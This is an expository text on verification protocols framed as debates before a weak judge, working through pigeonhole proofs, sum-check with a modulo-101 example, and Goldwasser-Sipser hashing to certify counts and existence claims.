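Suppose there are 11 pigeons and 10 holes, and the judge understands only statements built from "or" and "not". The defender's opponent in effect claims that every pigeon can have its own hole. This claim gives one statement for each pigeon, such as "pigeon 1 is in hole 1, or in hole 2, …, or in hole 10". It also gives one for each combination of a hole and a pair of pigeons, such as "pigeon 1 is not in hole 4, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 4". The defender has to derive a contradiction from these 11 + 550 = 561 statements.

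Resolution is a proof system whose main rule infers "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". Each step is easy to check, but Haken proved in 1985 that with n holes and n + 1 pigeons, every resolution proof has a length of at least 2^Ω(n), which is exponential in the number of holes, as *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) recounts. In *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds*, Raz describes results showing that however many pigeons are added, the length still grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

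If the judge can add, the proof becomes short. In the cutting planes proof system, each line is a linear inequality with whole-number coefficients, and each variable is 1 if a particular pigeon is in a particular hole and 0 if not. Let a, b and c be the variables for three pigeons and the same hole. The pairwise statements become a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5. Since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. The defender adds the remaining pigeons one at a time in the same way, until the judge accepts that each hole contains at most one of the 11. Summing over the 10 holes gives a total of at most 10, but each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the total is at least 11. The number of steps grows only polynomially with n.

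A proof system's language doesn't need to include numbers, as long as it can express them. Frege systems are the textbook systems of propositional logic, where each line can be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Buss showed in 1987 that they have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle. His formulas express the binary digits of a count, which lets the proof add numbers using only logical connectives.

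Another short proof avoids counting, but it needs definitions. Suppose 11 pigeons each had their own hole among 10 holes. Remove pigeon 11, and if another pigeon is in hole 10, move it into the hole that pigeon 11 left. Now 10 pigeons each have their own hole among 9 holes. After nine such rounds, two pigeons each have their own hole when there is only one hole, which is impossible. Cook and Reckhow used this idea. The statement "pigeon i is now in hole j" combines three statements about the previous round. The proof is short if the judge lets the defender define a new name for this statement at each round. Without new names, the defender has to write each statement in terms of the original positions, and after nine rounds one statement contains 3^9 = 19,683 references to them. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) surveys short proofs that all depended on a device of this general kind for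 introducing or reusing intermediate statements.

Judges somewhat stronger than Haken's can still be too weak for short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. One extension lets each line of a proof nest "and" and "or" to a fixed depth d. *On Small-depth Frege Proofs for PHP* (2024) proves that, for a version of the principle on an n by n grid, such proofs have size exponential in n^Ω(1/d). Another extension lets the judge reason about whether a sum is odd or even. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution* (2026) shows that proofs in this system have size at least 2^Ω(n/log² n) when each pigeon's hole is given as a binary number, much as a fingerprint is.

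Bisection lets a weak judge settle a dispute over a derivation of 2^100 lines by checking one line after 100 rounds, but only if the debaters know what the derivation contains at each midpoint. Debaters with unlimited computing power could work this out, but bounded debaters generally could not. The judge's weakness therefore makes the debaters' task harder, and with enough pigeons an honest defender may be unable to defend an obviously true claim.

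The remedy requires little work from the judge. To have an addition checked, the defender writes out the sum with its carries, and the opponent picks one column. In binary, the judge compares three input digits with two output digits, and a table with eight rows covers every case. The rules must let the debaters write lines that give the number of objects, so that they have a sum to dispute.

For SHA-256, even the short propositional proofs would be too long to use. Their length is polynomial in the number of holes, and here there are 2^256 holes, so no computer could store even the opening statements. The judge therefore has to accept the pigeonhole principle as a general rule about sizes. It doesn't have to take that rule on trust, because the defender can cite in one line a proof by induction from Lean's library mathlib that covers every finite size.

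## Checking an exact count by splitting and by sum-check

In the pigeonhole argument about SHA-256, both sizes were powers of two that anyone could read off. Other sizes take work to find, such as how many settings of a machine are safe, or how many groups of five people in a network all know each other. A judge limited to elementary checks can't do this counting. The defender can state a number, but then needs a way to defend it.

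### Splitting the set

Suppose the set consists of n-bit strings, and the judge can test whether any given string belongs to it. The defender claims that the set has N members. The simplest debate about this claim goes as follows.

1. The defender states how many members begin with 0 and how many begin with 1. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to N.
2. The opponent picks one of the two halves.
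3. The debaters do the same with the second bit, then the third, and so on.
4. After n rounds, a single string is left, with a claimed count of its own. The judge tests the string. The count should be 1 if the string belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't.

If N is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too. An opponent who picks a wrong count every time ends at a single string with a false count. If N is right and the defender states correct counts, every path ends at a string with a true count. For strings of 40 bits, the judge does 40 additions and one test, although there are about 1.1 trillion strings.

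The opponent has to know which half is misstated, which can be much harder than knowing that the total is wrong. Suppose that flipping every bit of a member always gives another member. The members then come in pairs, so an odd total must be false. If the defender claims 1,001 members, 500 in one half and 501 in the other, the opponent knows that one of these numbers is wrong, because each pair has one member in each half and the halves must therefore be equal. But the opponent can't tell from the pairing whether the true size of each half is 500 or 501. If the defender has added just one string that doesn't belong, an opponent who guesses in every round has a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of reaching it.

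Both debaters therefore need exact counts for whichever halves come up. For sets in general, every known way to get these counts takes exponential work, which bounded debaters can't do. Having the judge pick the half by coin toss wouldn't help, because the judge would do no better than the guessing opponent.

### Sum-check

The sum-check protocol, designed by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, needs no opponent. It turns the membership test into a polynomial, so the judge can detect a lie about a single string at almost any point they might check. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2018) gives the full protocol.

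The first step is to translate the formula that defines the set into a polynomial g, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A, "A and B" becomes AB, and "A or B" becomes A + B − AB. The polynomial equals 1 on every member of the set and 0 on every other string of zeros and ones, so the number of members is the sum of g over all such strings. Unlike the formula, g also has values when a variable is 2 or 37. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.

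Let d be the highest power to which any single variable appears in g. The defender claims that the sum is N.

1. The defender sends a polynomial s₁ in one variable, of degree at most d. It should be the sum of g over all zero-or-one values of x₂, …, xₙ, with x₁ left open.
2. The judge checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = N. This is the consistency test.
3. The judge picks a random number r₁ from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the defender. The claim is now that the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) over the remaining variables is s₁(r₁).
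4. They treat x₂ in the same way, then x₃, and so on. In each round, the defender's new polynomial must give values at 0 and 1 that add up to the value carried over from the round before.
5. After n rounds, there is nothing left to sum. The judge evaluates g(r₁, …, rₙ) and accepts if it equals sₙ(rₙ).

The numbers s₁(0) and s₁(1) are the sizes of the two halves, as in the splitting debate. Here, though, the judge continues from a random point that almost certainly lies in neither half, rather than following one of them.

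If the claim is false, the correct polynomial fails the consistency test, so the defender has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d zeros. The chance that they agree at the random point is therefore at most d/p. If they don't agree there, the next round starts with another false claim, and if this continues to the end, the judge's own evaluation shows that the final claim is false. By the union bound, the chance of an agreement in at least one of the n rounds is at most the sum of the chances for each round, so the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p, even if the defender has unlimited computing power.

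The judge does the last evaluation one connective at a time, so a formula with 1,000 connectives takes at most 3,000 additions, subtractions and multiplications. A judge who can't do that many can bring back an opponent for this step alone and use the gate-by-gate check from the circuit debate, since the opponent can find a wrong value by redoing the arithmetic.

### A false count of four, modulo 101

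For example, the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" becomes g = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃. Three of the eight strings make it true (011, 101 and 111), but the defender claims there are four. Every variable in g has a power of at most 1, so the defender sends polynomials of degree 1.

With x₁ left open, the true polynomial is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The defender needs a total of 4 and sends 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 and passes the consistency test. If the judge then picks 37, the defender's polynomial gives 75 and the true one gives 38. The defender must now defend the claim that g(37, x₂, x₃) adds up to 75 over the four combinations of values of x₂ and x₃.

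In the second round, the true polynomial is 37 − 36x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 37 and 1, which sum to 38. The defender needs a sum of 75, so it sends 37 + x. In the third round, it sends 42x instead of the true polynomial, 59x.

| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Random point | Value claimed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | 2x + 1 | 37 | 75 | 38 |
| 2 | 37 − 36x | 37 + x | 5 | 42 | 59 |
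| 3 | 59x | 42x | 10 | 16 | 85 |

The judge then computes g(37, 5, 10) = (37 + 5 − 185) × 10 = −1,430, which is 85 modulo 101. The defender is committed to 16, so the judge rejects.

The defender could have won by luck. The polynomials 2x + 1 and x + 1 agree at 0, so if the judge had picked 0 in the first round, the next claim would have been true and the defender could have answered honestly from then on. The defender gets one such chance in each of the three rounds, so the lie succeeds with probability at most 3 × 1/101, or just under 3%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 (about 2.3 × 10¹⁸), the same lie would succeed about once in 800 quadrillion attempts.

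The prime also has to be larger than any possible count. Modulo 101, a claim of 104 members is the same as a claim of 3. Here 101 is large enough because there are only eight strings, but for strings of 100 bits the prime would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰.

### What the honest defender has to compute

Sum-check uses random numbers in place of an opponent who can locate the error, which introduces a small chance of a wrong verdict. The defender may still face an infeasible computation. To find s₁ for a formula with 100 variables by going through the strings, the defender has to evaluate g at about 2¹⁰⁰ points. Some sets have shortcuts, but there is probably no general one. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that if an honest prover could always show in polynomial time that a formula has no solution, every problem in NP would have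 an efficient randomised algorithm, which few researchers believe.

The work is more manageable when the number of objects is only moderately large, as in Goldreich's example of groups of mutual acquaintances. In a network of 1,024 people, a name takes 10 bits, so a list of five people takes 50 bits, and there are about 1.1 quadrillion such lists. The polynomial for "these five people all know each other" is a product of ten factors, one for each pair, and no variable has a power above 4. The defender's work is roughly proportional to the number of lists, which a large computer can handle. The judge takes part in 50 rounds and then goes through the network's list of acquaintances ten times to evaluate the polynomial at one point. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of error is less than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Each group appears in 120 orders, so the defender has to claim 120 times the number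 of groups. If the total is zero, the judge has confirmed that no such group exists, which a list of examples could not show.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this to many other computations. Their protocol applies when a circuit arranged in relatively few layers can compute the answer. Suppose each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Number the gates in each layer in binary, and let V(z) be the value of gate z in one layer and W(a) the value of gate a in the layer below. Then V(z) is the sum, over all pairs of gates a and b in the lower layer, of

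add(z, a, b) × (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(z, a, b) × W(a) × W(b),

where add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. All of these functions extend to polynomials, so a claim about V at one point is a claim about a sum, and the judge can use sum-check on it. At the end of that sum-check, the judge needs the values of W at two random points. The defender states them, and a further short exchange merges the two into a claim about W at a single point. The judge then moves down a layer and starts again. At the bottom is the input, which the judge can evaluate directly.

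The defender now sums over gates instead of over every possible string, so its work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. Apart from logarithmic factors, the judge's work grows only with the input length plus the number of layers. In a circuit with 20 layers of 50,000 gates each, a gate number takes 16 bits and a pair takes 32, so the debate lasts about 640 rounds (32 per layer), not counting the merging. The wiring has to be regular enough for the judge to evaluate the polynomials for add and mult without reading the whole circuit diagram.

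This doesn't help with an arbitrary formula in 100 variables. A circuit that tests every string and adds up the results would have few layers but more than 2¹⁰⁰ gates, and the honest defender would have to evaluate all of them.

### Measured costs

People long treated sum-check as a tool for proving complexity theorems, because the honest provers in those theorems go through every string even when a good program could avoid it. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, built a prover around binary decision diagrams, which are truth tables compressed by storing identical parts only once. Some solvers already compute such a diagram for every part of a formula. Couillard and colleagues found that these diagrams, together with the intermediate steps in building them, represent exactly the polynomials the prover needs.

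Their protocol starts from the fact that if no variable in g has a power above 1, the count is 2ⁿ times the value of g when every variable is one half. In the example above, g(½, ½, ½) is 3/8, and 8 × 3/8 = 3, so the judge could have found the count without help. This method fails when a formula repeats a variable. For example, "x and x" becomes x², which is ¼ at x = ½, so the method gives 2 × ¼ = ½, although the true count is 1. Replacing x² with x corrects the count without changing any value at 0 or 1. The prover mostly has to convince the verifier that it has made all such replacements correctly.

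Couillard and colleagues tested their program, blic, on 172 logic formulas containing "for all" and "there is". It solved 96 of them within ten minutes each, compared with between 87 and 98 for three established solvers. They report a 2.8-fold overhead for the prover over computing the diagrams alone. The chance of error never exceeded 10⁻⁸·⁹, or about 1 in 800 million, and running the check again reduces it further. On the largest version of a domino-placing game, the verifier took about one second and exchanged 132 MiB with the prover. For the same problem, a conventional solver produced a proof of more than 7,400 MiB, which took about 86 minutes to check. Some of that gap arises because the conventional solver and its checker are written in Python.

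These diagrams grow too large for many practical problems, so later work has moved towards resolution, the proof system in which pigeonhole proofs are exponentially long. Czerner and colleagues built a protocol for an early resolution method, Davis-Putnam. They generated 108 formulas from families known to be hard, including the pigeonhole principle, and their program solved 79. The prover was slower by a nearly constant factor, and the verifier took about four orders of magnitude less total time than a program that read the written proofs. But modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis-Putnam, so a user would gain little in practice.

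*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any resolution proof by adding a second prover that must not communicate with the first. On the larger formulas in its tests, which had at most 250 variables, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker, but the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver took to find the proof. The tested program omits the protocol's check that the answers come from a polynomial of the right form, and assumes that they do.

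The second prover resembles the separately questioned copy in cross-examination, whose answers cannot depend on what the first copy heard. It is not an opponent. Czerner and colleagues warn that a verifier cannot confirm that two provers are independent. An overseer that runs both copies of a language model is better placed to confirm this, because it controls what each copy reads.

### When people decide what belongs

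None of these tools would work if membership in the set were a black-box judgement. Suppose a contract has three optional clauses, and a lawyer judges whether each of the eight possible drafts is acceptable. The defender claims that exactly three drafts are acceptable. Sum-check can begin as before, but in the last step the judge needs the value at a point such as (37, 5, 10), and no draft corresponds to that point because each clause is either left out (0) or included (1).

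We can still define a value at (37, 5, 10). Exactly one polynomial in three variables matches the lawyer's verdicts on the eight drafts and has no variable raised to a power above 1. Its value at this point is a weighted sum of all eight verdicts, and none of the weights is zero, because none of the three numbers is 0 or 1. So the judge has to ask for every verdict. With 20 optional clauses, that means verdicts on 1,048,576 drafts, and a judge who had them all could count the acceptable drafts directly. The splitting debate needs only one verdict, because it ends at an actual draft.

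A cleverer single-prover protocol can't avoid this in general. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 ICML paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi, cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol covers every computation with black-box questions. If the result depends on every answer being right, a verifier who skips any question may miss the one answer the prover falsified. An exact count depends on every answer in this way, because changing one verdict changes the total by one.

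Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough in two special cases. They see this as a way to avoid assuming that two debaters are equally capable and that one of them is truthful.

In the first case, the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small share of the black-box answers change. In their most efficient protocol, the prover lists every question and answer in the computation, sends a short fingerprint of the list, and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these answers. The judge picks random entries, the prover reveals them, and the judge asks a person the same questions. Suppose the output stays the same when up to 1% of the answers change. If the prover has falsified no more than that, the output is still correct. If the prover has falsified more, about 460 questions give the judge a 99% chance of catching it, whether the list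 has a million answers or a billion.

This protocol relies on collisions, meaning two lists with the same fingerprint, being infeasible to find. A prover who could find one might be able to wait until the judge had picked the entries and then reveal whichever list looked better. The guarantee therefore covers only provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but the judge has to do more work.

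It is less clear how many computations are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that the outcome shouldn't depend on a few human answers, since people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, but not against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose a result depends on each of a million verdicts, each decided by a majority of five people. The prover can reverse one verdict by changing three of the five million answers, and the judge would have to check well over a million answers to have a good chance of seeing any of the three.

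For a bare existence claim, the robust protocol also adds little to what a judge could do alone. The claim that at least one of a million drafts is acceptable stays true under any change to 1% of the verdicts only if more than 10,000 drafts are acceptable. The judge could then find one by reading a few hundred drafts at random. The protocol is more useful when the answers are used in a longer calculation that would be a lot of work to repeat.

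In the second case, the black box itself computes a polynomial of low degree and can answer at points like (37, 5, 10), so the judge needs to ask it only one question. Chen and colleagues give a database as an example, because there is a standard way to extend its entries to such a polynomial. Someone the judge trusts would still have to compute the extended values, which depend on the whole database. The lawyer in the earlier example can't answer questions of this kind.

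### From a count to an existence claim

The simplest way to prove existence from a count is to certify that the count is positive. If a judge has used sum-check to verify that exactly three strings make the formula true, the judge knows that at least one does without having seen any of them.

The defender can also count the bad objects, meaning those that lack the property. Five of the eight strings make the formula false, and 5 is less than 8, so some string makes it true. With exact counts, this is equivalent to counting the objects that have the property, but an upper limit on the number of bad objects is often easier to find than an exact count. If an object can be bad in two ways, adding up the two kinds may count it twice, but the argument still works as long as the total is less than the number of objects. A count known only to within a factor of two can also be enough.

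However, a defender who can honestly state exact counts can usually produce a witness too. In the example, one of the three strings begins with 0 and two begin with 1. The defender can take the half with two strings, find that one of them has 0 as its second bit, and continue to 101. For strings of n bits, this takes n steps, and each step uses a count that the defender would need in a splitting debate anyway. A judge that can check membership should therefore ask for a witness instead of checking the count.

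An exact count is more useful when the existence claim concerns something other than a member of the counted set. For instance, about 2^257.1 messages of 370 bits have no two adjacent 1s. That is more than twice the number of SHA-256 fingerprints, so two such messages must have the same fingerprint. The defender can compute the count with a few hundred additions, because the count for each length is the sum of the counts for the two previous lengths. If the rule for allowed messages were more complicated, the judge might need a protocol like the one in blic to check the count. In either case, repeatedly halving the set leads the defender to an allowed message, but not to two with the same fingerprint.

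## Approximate counts with random hashing

An exact count of acceptable contract drafts changes whenever the lawyer changes one verdict, but many existence arguments need only a rough count. In 1986, Goldwasser and Sipser designed a protocol in which a defender shows that a set is large, to within a factor of two, by producing some of its members.

The defender claims that a set S has at least K members. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe one round as follows.

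1. The judge draws a random hash function, which assigns every object to one of M targets, where M is a power of two between 2K and 4K. The judge also draws one of the targets at random.
2. The defender looks for a member of S that hashes to this target and sends it.
3. The judge computes the object's hash and tests whether it belongs to S. The round succeeds if it passes both checks.

A larger set is more likely to have a member that hashes to the target. A dishonest defender can't improve its chances by sending an object outside S, because it would fail the membership test. But the debaters have to fix the definition of S before the judge draws anything, because a defender who could change it afterwards would only need to let in one object that hashes to the target.

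### A contract with six optional clauses

Suppose a contract has six optional clauses, and the defender claims that a lawyer would accept at least four of the 64 possible drafts. The judge needs eight targets, so each hash has three binary digits. For each digit, the judge selects clauses by tossing a coin for each one. The digit is 1 if the draft contains an odd number of the selected clauses and 0 otherwise.

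Say the judge selects clauses 1, 3 and 4 for the first digit, clauses 2, 3 and 6 for the second, and clauses 1, 5 and 6 for the third. The four acceptable drafts, written with a 1 for each clause they include, then hash as follows.

| Acceptable draft | Hash |
|---|---|
| 110100 | 011 |
| 001011 | 100 |
| 101110 | 110 |
| 010001 | 001 |

If the target is 110, the defender sends 101110, the judge checks the three digits, and the lawyer confirms that the draft is acceptable. If the target is 000, the defender has nothing to send and the round fails. With this hash function, the defender succeeds for four of the eight targets. If two of the drafts had shared a hash, the defender would have succeeded for only three.

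### Why larger sets succeed more often

Let s be the number of members of S. Each member lands on the target with probability 1/M, so by the union bound the chance that at least one does is at most s/M.

This sum counts an outcome twice if two members land on the target, so for a lower limit we subtract the chance that both members of a pair land there. Two different drafts differ in at least one clause, and a coin toss decides whether that clause affects a given digit. Each digit therefore agrees for the two drafts half the time, and both drafts land on a random target with probability 1/M². There are s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of success is at least

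s/M − s(s − 1)/(2M²).

With eight targets, a set of four succeeds at least 40.6% of the time and a set of two at most 25%. In general, with M = 2K targets, a set of K members succeeds at least 37.5% of the time and a set of K/2 members at most 25%. A set with more than K members succeeds at least as often as a set of K, because the defender can ignore the extra members.

The judge therefore learns little from one round but can separate the two cases by repeating it. If the judge runs 300 rounds with fresh random draws and requires at least 93 successes, a set of K/2 members passes about 1% of the time, and a set of K members fails about 1% of the time. The protocol has no guarantee for sizes between K/2 and K.

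### Counting what a lawyer accepts

Sum-check fails for contract drafts because it ends at a point that corresponds to no draft. With random hashing, the judge tests only real objects, so membership can be a black-box judgement. Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments* that human judges could do the membership tests in their protocols for the same task.

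The judge could also test drafts at random and count how many are acceptable. This works when acceptable drafts are common, but Rubinfeld and Lin (2026) note in *Lecture 9* that the number of tests grows with the ratio of all objects to those being counted. If a contract has 100 optional clauses and 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ drafts are acceptable, the lawyer would have to read about a trillion drafts, on average, to find an acceptable one. With hashing, 300 rounds require at most 300 verdicts.

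The defender has to do the searching instead. To certify 2⁶⁰ drafts, the judge uses 61 binary digits. The defender can solve the resulting equations, but about 550 billion drafts satisfy them, and on average at most about one of those is acceptable. Unless the defender understands what makes a draft acceptable, it has to predict the lawyer's verdict on one draft after another. A bounded defender may therefore know that a set is large but still fail to certify it.

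The search is easier if the defender already has a list of members. Suppose it holds a million acceptable documents and wants to convince the judge that it has more than 500,000. Chaidos and colleagues show that about 135 documents are enough to reduce the chance of error in either direction to 1 in 2¹²⁸, if the hash function behaves like a random one. The defender looks for a sequence of documents that hashes to a rare value. Trying every sequence would take exponential time, so their method builds sequences one document at a time and drops any whose beginning fails a hash test. This makes the work grow roughly in proportion to the size of the collection.

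Even rare errors by the lawyer matter, because the protocol counts every draft that the lawyer would accept, including those accepted by mistake. In the example with 100 clauses, a lawyer who wrongly accepts one bad draft in a billion adds about 2⁷⁰ drafts to the count, a thousand times as many as the good ones. A dishonest defender is free to search for these bad drafts.

### Certified inputs and an unknown collision

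The set members that the defender shows needn't be examples of what it claims exists. For example, the contract from the pigeonhole argument might now have 300 places with alternative wordings. Some combinations of wordings clash, and a lawyer has to decide whether a version keeps the intended meaning. The defender wants to show that two acceptable versions have the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

It claims that at least 2²⁵⁷ versions are acceptable, and the judge uses 2²⁵⁸ targets. If about one version in a thousand is in fact acceptable, there are about 2²⁹⁰ of them, far more than the defender claimed. Each target then has billions of acceptable versions on it. If the two wordings at each spot are equally long, the defender can find versions on the target by solving linear equations, and it needs to try only about a thousand of these. (The judge hashes the text itself, so that two sets of choices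 that give the same text count once.)

An honest defender would succeed in almost every round, so the judge can demand ten successes in a row. If there were at most 2²⁵⁶ acceptable versions, each round would succeed at most a quarter of the time, and all ten would succeed less than once in a million attempts. If all ten do succeed, the judge can conclude that two acceptable versions share a fingerprint. The lawyer has to read only ten contracts, even though those ten almost certainly have different fingerprints and nobody can name a pair that matches.

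The protocol can also support a claim that something does not exist. Arora and Barak use it to show that two networks have different structures, meaning that no renumbering of one gives the other. For example, two networks of six people, neither with any symmetry, can each be numbered in 720 ways. Together they produce 1,440 different numbered networks if their structures differ, but only 720 if their structures are the same. The defender certifies the larger number by showing numbered networks, each with the renumbering that produces it from one of the originals.

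Before Goldwasser and Sipser, Sipser and Gács used a collision to certify a count. In their protocol, as Chaidos and colleagues recount, the prover showed two members of S to which a random hash function gave the same value. The pigeonhole principle guarantees such a pair when S is large enough, and one is unlikely to exist when S is small.

### Showing that a set is small

Suppose the defender instead claims that at most N drafts are acceptable. It can't show this by returning nothing, since it may not have searched for any.

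It could try to show that many drafts are unacceptable. But even if no draft were acceptable, a protocol with a factor-of-two gap would only establish that more than half are unacceptable. A narrower gap helps when acceptable drafts make up a sizeable share of the total. To tell whether 10% or 20% of drafts are acceptable, the judge has to distinguish 90% unacceptable from 80%. But if 2⁶⁰ out of 2¹⁰⁰ drafts are acceptable, doubling that number changes the number of unacceptable drafts by less than one part in a trillion.

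A general protocol for showing in a few rounds that a set is small probably doesn't exist. Adding 50 unused variables to a logic formula multiplies its number of solutions by 2⁵⁰, so a formula with no solution still has none, while any other formula ends up with at least 2⁵⁰. Such a protocol could therefore prove in a few rounds that a formula has no solution. Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* cites a proof by Boppana, Håstad and Zachos that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP that most researchers believe has infinitely many distinct levels.

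Fortnow's own protocol avoids this by giving the judge a random member of S that the defender hasn't seen. The judge draws a random hash function, tells the defender the function and the member's hash, and asks which member it is. If S has four members and there are 64 possible hashes, another member has the same hash less than 5% of the time, so the defender can almost always identify the right one. If S has 6,400 members, about 100 of them share the hash, and the defender can only guess.

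Fortnow's proven gap is much wider than a factor of two. For the defender to succeed at least 90% of the time with a small set and at most 10% of the time with a large one, the large set must be more than 800 times as large as the small one. The judge can narrow this gap by using ten independent secret members and asking for all ten. The protocol then measures the set of lists of ten members, and doubling the size of S makes that set 1,024 times larger.

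The secret is harder to obtain here than in the network example. There, the judge can pick one of the two networks and shuffle its numbering in private, but no such method produces a random acceptable draft. If the defender supplied the draft, the defender would know the answer. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) reports that Aiello and Håstad used the same secret-sample protocol in related work, and that later protocols relied on approximate statistics about the set's size that the verifier already had. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) replaces the secret in another protocol with a table of probabilities that the verifier checks first.

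### What an opponent can add

An opponent can challenge an upper limit without any secret. If the defender claims that at most N drafts are acceptable, the opponent can claim that there are at least 2N and run the Goldwasser-Sipser protocol as the prover. If the defender's claim is true, the opponent will usually fail. Either debater can therefore prove that the set is larger than the other says. *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) describes a general form of this, in which a verifier runs one interactive proof with a prover arguing for "yes" and then another with a prover arguing for "no".

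This works only if the opponent can find members that hash to the target. If that search is too hard for a bounded opponent, a false claim that the set is small will go unrefuted.

The opponent could instead supply the secret member in Fortnow's protocol, which moves the search back to the defender. The opponent picks a member and shows it only to the judge, who tests it and then draws the hash function. If the set is small, the defender can probably identify the member from its hash, whichever one the opponent picked. If the set is large and the opponent picks at random, the defender has to guess. The opponent now needs to produce only one member, but the choice has to be unpredictable, and a defender that is a copy of the same model might guess which members the opponent would think of.

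The opponent can also help with membership tests. When the defender sends a draft with a flaw that the lawyer would miss, the opponent can point it out. If proving membership takes a long argument, the two can debate it before the judge decides. *Primes via Zeros* (2025) gives a four-round version of the hashing protocol for sets whose membership is checked by an interactive proof, though that version has only one prover.

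### The margin that a pigeonhole argument needs

In the SHA-256 example, the defender had to claim 2²⁵⁷ acceptable versions even though any number above 2²⁵⁶ guarantees a collision. A successful claim of K members rules out only sets of K/2 or fewer, so K must be at least twice the number of places. The earlier set of 370-bit messages with no two adjacent 1s just meets this requirement, with about 2²⁵⁷·¹ members.

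The contract with the optional "very" at two neighbouring spots has only 3 × 2²⁵⁵ different versions, 1.5 times the number of fingerprints. A collision certainly exists, but the size of the set falls in the range where the protocol gives no guarantee. The defender can add one more spot with two wordings, which doubles the number of versions.

If the set can't be enlarged, the debaters can count pairs of versions instead, with repeats allowed. There are 2.25 times as many pairs of versions as pairs of fingerprints, which is more than the required factor of two. The judge then tests two versions per round, and the defender has to find a pair that hashes to the target, which may be a much harder search. *Primes via Zeros* notes that the original protocol also works with a slightly smaller factor, such as 1.9. Neither method is practical for very small margins. With 367 people and 366 birthdays,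 the judge would have to test lists of 255 people in every round, which is more work than counting the people directly.

This assumes that the judge knows the number of places, as it does for SHA-256, where the output length determines it. If the number of places is also an estimate, the defender needs an upper limit on it. If an opponent can successfully challenge that limit only when it is wrong by a factor of two or more, the true number of places may be almost twice the defender's limit, and the true number of objects may be just over half the defender's count. The defender then has to claim at least four times as many objects as places.

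## The probabilistic method, and when it yields an instance

In the introduction's example of the probabilistic method, coin tosses decide who knows whom among 100 people. The example follows Paul Erdős's 1947 argument about Ramsey's theorem. The theorem says that any large enough crowd contains a uniform group, meaning ten people who all know each other or ten who are all strangers. Erdős's argument gives a crowd size at which uniform groups can still be avoided.

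With 32 people, there are 496 pairs and 64,512,240 groups of ten. Each group contains 45 pairs, so it is uniform with probability 2 × 2⁻⁴⁵ = 2⁻⁴⁴. By the union bound, the chance that at least one group is uniform is at most 64,512,240 × 2⁻⁴⁴, or about 3.7 in a million. Almost every pattern of acquaintance therefore has no uniform group of ten.

The judge has to accept that the list of bad events is complete, that each probability is right, and that the total is below 1. Here all the probabilities are equal, so the total takes one multiplication. If they differed, the debaters could split the sum as they split an exact count.

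### How the opponent can attack

The list of bad events may be incomplete. For 101 people, the full sum is 1.09, which proves nothing. A defender who lists only the groups of mutual acquaintances gets 0.55 and claims success. The opponent then describes a crowd in which everyone is a stranger to everyone else, a bad pattern that none of the listed events covers.

The defender may also multiply the probabilities of events that are not independent. Suppose it tosses one coin per person and lets two people know each other if their coins agree. Each pair still has a one-half chance of being acquainted, and any two pairs are independent of each other. But at least 16 of the 32 people must have the same result, so there is always a group of ten mutual acquaintances. To expose the error, the opponent only has to name three people, A, B and C. If A's coin agrees with B's and B's agrees with C's,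 then A's must agree with C's, so the three pairs are not independent.

Or a number may be wrong. A defender who counts 50 pairs in a group of ten instead of 45 makes every bad event look 32 times rarer. With 128 people, that brings the sum down from about 13 to 0.4. The judge can settle this by adding 9 + 8 + … + 1. (For 32 people, the sum is so far below 1 that the same mistake would not affect the conclusion.)

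The union bound doesn't require the bad events to be independent, and here they are not, because two groups of ten may share members.

### Drawing an instance

With 32 people, the defender hardly needs the proof. It can toss 496 coins and submit the result, and a computer can check every group of ten. If a group is uniform, which is unlikely, the defender tosses again. The claim then has a witness, and the ordinary witness rule applies.

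With 32,768 people and groups of 30, the sum falls to about 2 in 10²⁸, so a random pattern is almost certain to work. Storing the pattern takes only 67 megabytes, but there are about 10¹⁰³ groups to rule out, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. The opponent can refute a bad pattern by naming 30 people, and the judge then looks up their 435 pairs.

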